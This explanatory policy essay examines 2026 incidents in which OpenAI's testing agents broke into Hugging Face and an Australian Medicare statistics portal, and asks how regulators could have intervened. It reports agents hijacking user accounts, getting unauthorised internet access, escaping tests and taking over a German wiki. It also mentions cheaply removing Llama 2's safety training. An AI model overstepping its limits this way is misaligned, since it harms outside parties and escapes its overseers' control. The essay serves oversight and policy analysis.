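In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The earliest comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, which reported the findings of independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller.

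| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site | OpenAI, which seems to have missed it at the time |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents getting unauthorised internet access | OpenAI |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI treated an outage as a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, by stopping the test; Hugging Face, by containing the intrusion |
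| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement | Investigators, who did not know whose agents were responsible |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, told Hugging Face and announced it | Any regulator with power over OpenAI's testing |
| Late August | The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information | The European Commission |
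| 16 November | California's attorney general sued OpenAI | A state court |

No public authority could have prevented the break-in, because none knew about the warning signs. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it went to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Officials therefore did not know which company to send an order to until a week after the intrusion ended.

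OpenAI had several chances to act, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. The company accepts that it should have responded earlier.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs before the Hugging Face hack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that his suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law through its testing. Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before release, but Bonta sued four months after the attack.

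The second incident did less harm, but the government took longer to learn of it. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using documents tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who could have acted |
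|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | OpenAI, which did not notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | OpenAI, by telling Australia |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email | Services Australia |
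| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline | Both agencies |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it | Ministers |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and another four weeks to report it. The news then took nine days to reach the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. On 24 September, he complained publicly that OpenAI had waited "way too long". The complaint was fair, but his own government had not noticed the intrusion either. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), he also gave the date of the breach as 18 July, a month after it happened. The government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information.

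### What reporting duties miss

The obvious remedy is to make companies report incidents. In July 2025, only China and the EU required this for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). American state laws have since added reporting duties, but with narrow definitions. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the Hugging Face attack to argue for better information-sharing requirements. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's rules did cover that attack but may not cover future ones.

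OpenAI's reports suggest that the EU's threshold for reporting incidents is unclear. The company filed a formal report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, but not after an incident at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. Those incidents may be the most useful to report, since a regulator would still have time to act.

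A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. The Straits Times found that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by going back through billions of training and test runs. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

A duty to monitor models during testing may therefore matter more than a shorter reporting deadline. In August, OpenAI asked California to add such a duty to SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This finding is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what to look for.

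Employees may notice a danger before their leaders do, as the OpenAI team did in May. But the whistleblower channels in California and the EU do not help if the staff who see a problem do not realise how serious it is. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that several people familiar with the matter told Reuters in July about earlier strange behaviour by OpenAI's models. The attack was already public by then. It is hard to say whether stronger whistleblower protection would have led to a warning in May.

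### Models that never leave the company

The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public. Developers often keep a model in-house for months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about six months, and they never release some research models. Powers over products on the market may not apply to internal deployment or testing, although some bills in Congress would cover such use.

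The AI Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to update the Act for models that escape a test. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can already apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. Under this interpretation, the Commission could act after an escape, but it is unclear whether officials could demand a safer test beforehand. The incident commitments in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice apply throughout a model's life, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

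So far, the companies have decided when to stop. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

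No order or formal request behind any of these decisions has become public. Officials may have influenced them, given the European Commission's questions and the June export-control order. But the companies chose what to stop and when to restart. No regulator is known to have checked that the training had stopped, or to have approved restarting it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could examine unreleased models and see failed tests before the company announced anything.

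There is little evidence yet of how well this works. The nearest example is the review of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. Their 91-page analysis covered only events between 7 and 13 July, as OpenAI had requested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates made sense for studying the attack itself, but they left out the warning signs in May and the days OpenAI took to identify its own agents, both of which a regulator would particularly want to understand.

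Bank regulators have more experience with embedded examiners. American regulators station them at the largest banks, with a legal right to see the banks' records. But examiners can find a problem without getting it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough. An embedded AI evaluator would need a scope that the company cannot narrow, permission to report to a public authority, and someone at that authority who can stop a test.

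### Testing staff and access

Officials also need people who can judge what AI companies show them. CAISI's small budget makes this hard in the United States. As of May 2026, Britain's better-funded AI Security Institute was the only public body in Europe that had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The institute has no legal right to that access.

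The European Commission, by contrast, had a statute behind it but no access to the model. By May it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered to share its new cybersecurity model. Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos after months of EU requests, The Next Web reported. The Commission's new power to fine a company for blocking an evaluation should make it less dependent on companies' goodwill.

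A regulator that relies on a company for access to its models has a reason not to upset it, because the company might share the next one late or not at all. Governments are also customers. The United States would find it awkward to withdraw Mythos, for example, if the National Security Agency had come to rely on it.

Expertise also doesn't help if nobody asks for it. Australia had launched an AI Safety Institute in early 2026, but Services Australia had not contacted it by 19 September, more than a week after OpenAI's email. When a minister's adviser asked about this, the agency's security chief offered to "circle back with them next week", Information Age reports. A rule on whom to notify might have helped, but hiring more testers would not have.

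### Why nobody can recall published weights

In June, Anthropic could switch off two models within hours because its customers never had the weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, regulators can order a stop to further official downloads but cannot delete the copies that people already have.

In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. Safeguards are also easy to remove from a downloaded model. Later that year, Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that they could undo the safety training of a version of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for less than $200. A developer can publish a safer version, but people who have the old one don't have to switch.

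An order could still reach

- download sites such as Hugging Face, which could remove the model and make it harder for casual users to find;
- cloud companies, because the largest models need several expensive chips and many users rent them;
- businesses that sell products built on the model;
- the developer's next model, before it publishes the weights.

These measures would work better against ordinary businesses than against a criminal group with its own computers. Cloud companies would also need to know what their customers were running. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it never finalized the rule, so there is little evidence of how well such controls on computing power would work. These controls would also become less effective as developers fit the same abilities into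 smaller models.

The best time to intervene is before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer could first offer the model only as a hosted service, which it can withdraw, and publish the weights once outsiders have had time to test it. This would delay researchers and small companies that want to run the model themselves. For a model with serious hacking or biological abilities, the delay seems worth it, because the developer could not recall the weights after a mistake.

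### Moving, withholding and switching to a rival

A company that dislikes a regulator may threaten to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Moving a head office would achieve little, because the AI Act and the American state laws would still apply to a company that kept its customers in those places. A developer leaving the United States would also have to move its researchers and find new data centres, and US export controls might still apply to its technology.

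Withholding a product is much easier. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American and British launch, because Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information. Such a delay helps a privacy regulator protect local users, but it does much less to prevent hacking, because an attacker elsewhere can use the model against a European hospital.

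Stopping one company may also send its customers to a rival. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of its break with Anthropic, though there seems to be no public data on where Fable 5's users went while the model was offline. Blocking one model removes little of the risk if several rivals have the same dangerous ability, as Anthropic said was the case in June. Blocking a model that is well ahead delays the risk, though perhaps not for long, since in August OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its own models soon.

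The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws have proposed a joint agreement to deal with this rivalry. On 4 September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech asked the leading developers to negotiate a shared pace of development and let third parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Such a pact would reassure a careful company that its competitors were slowing down too. But companies that agree to hold back products may face antitrust claims, and any developer outside the pact would gain customers. The White House Accord later that month contains no commitment on pace.
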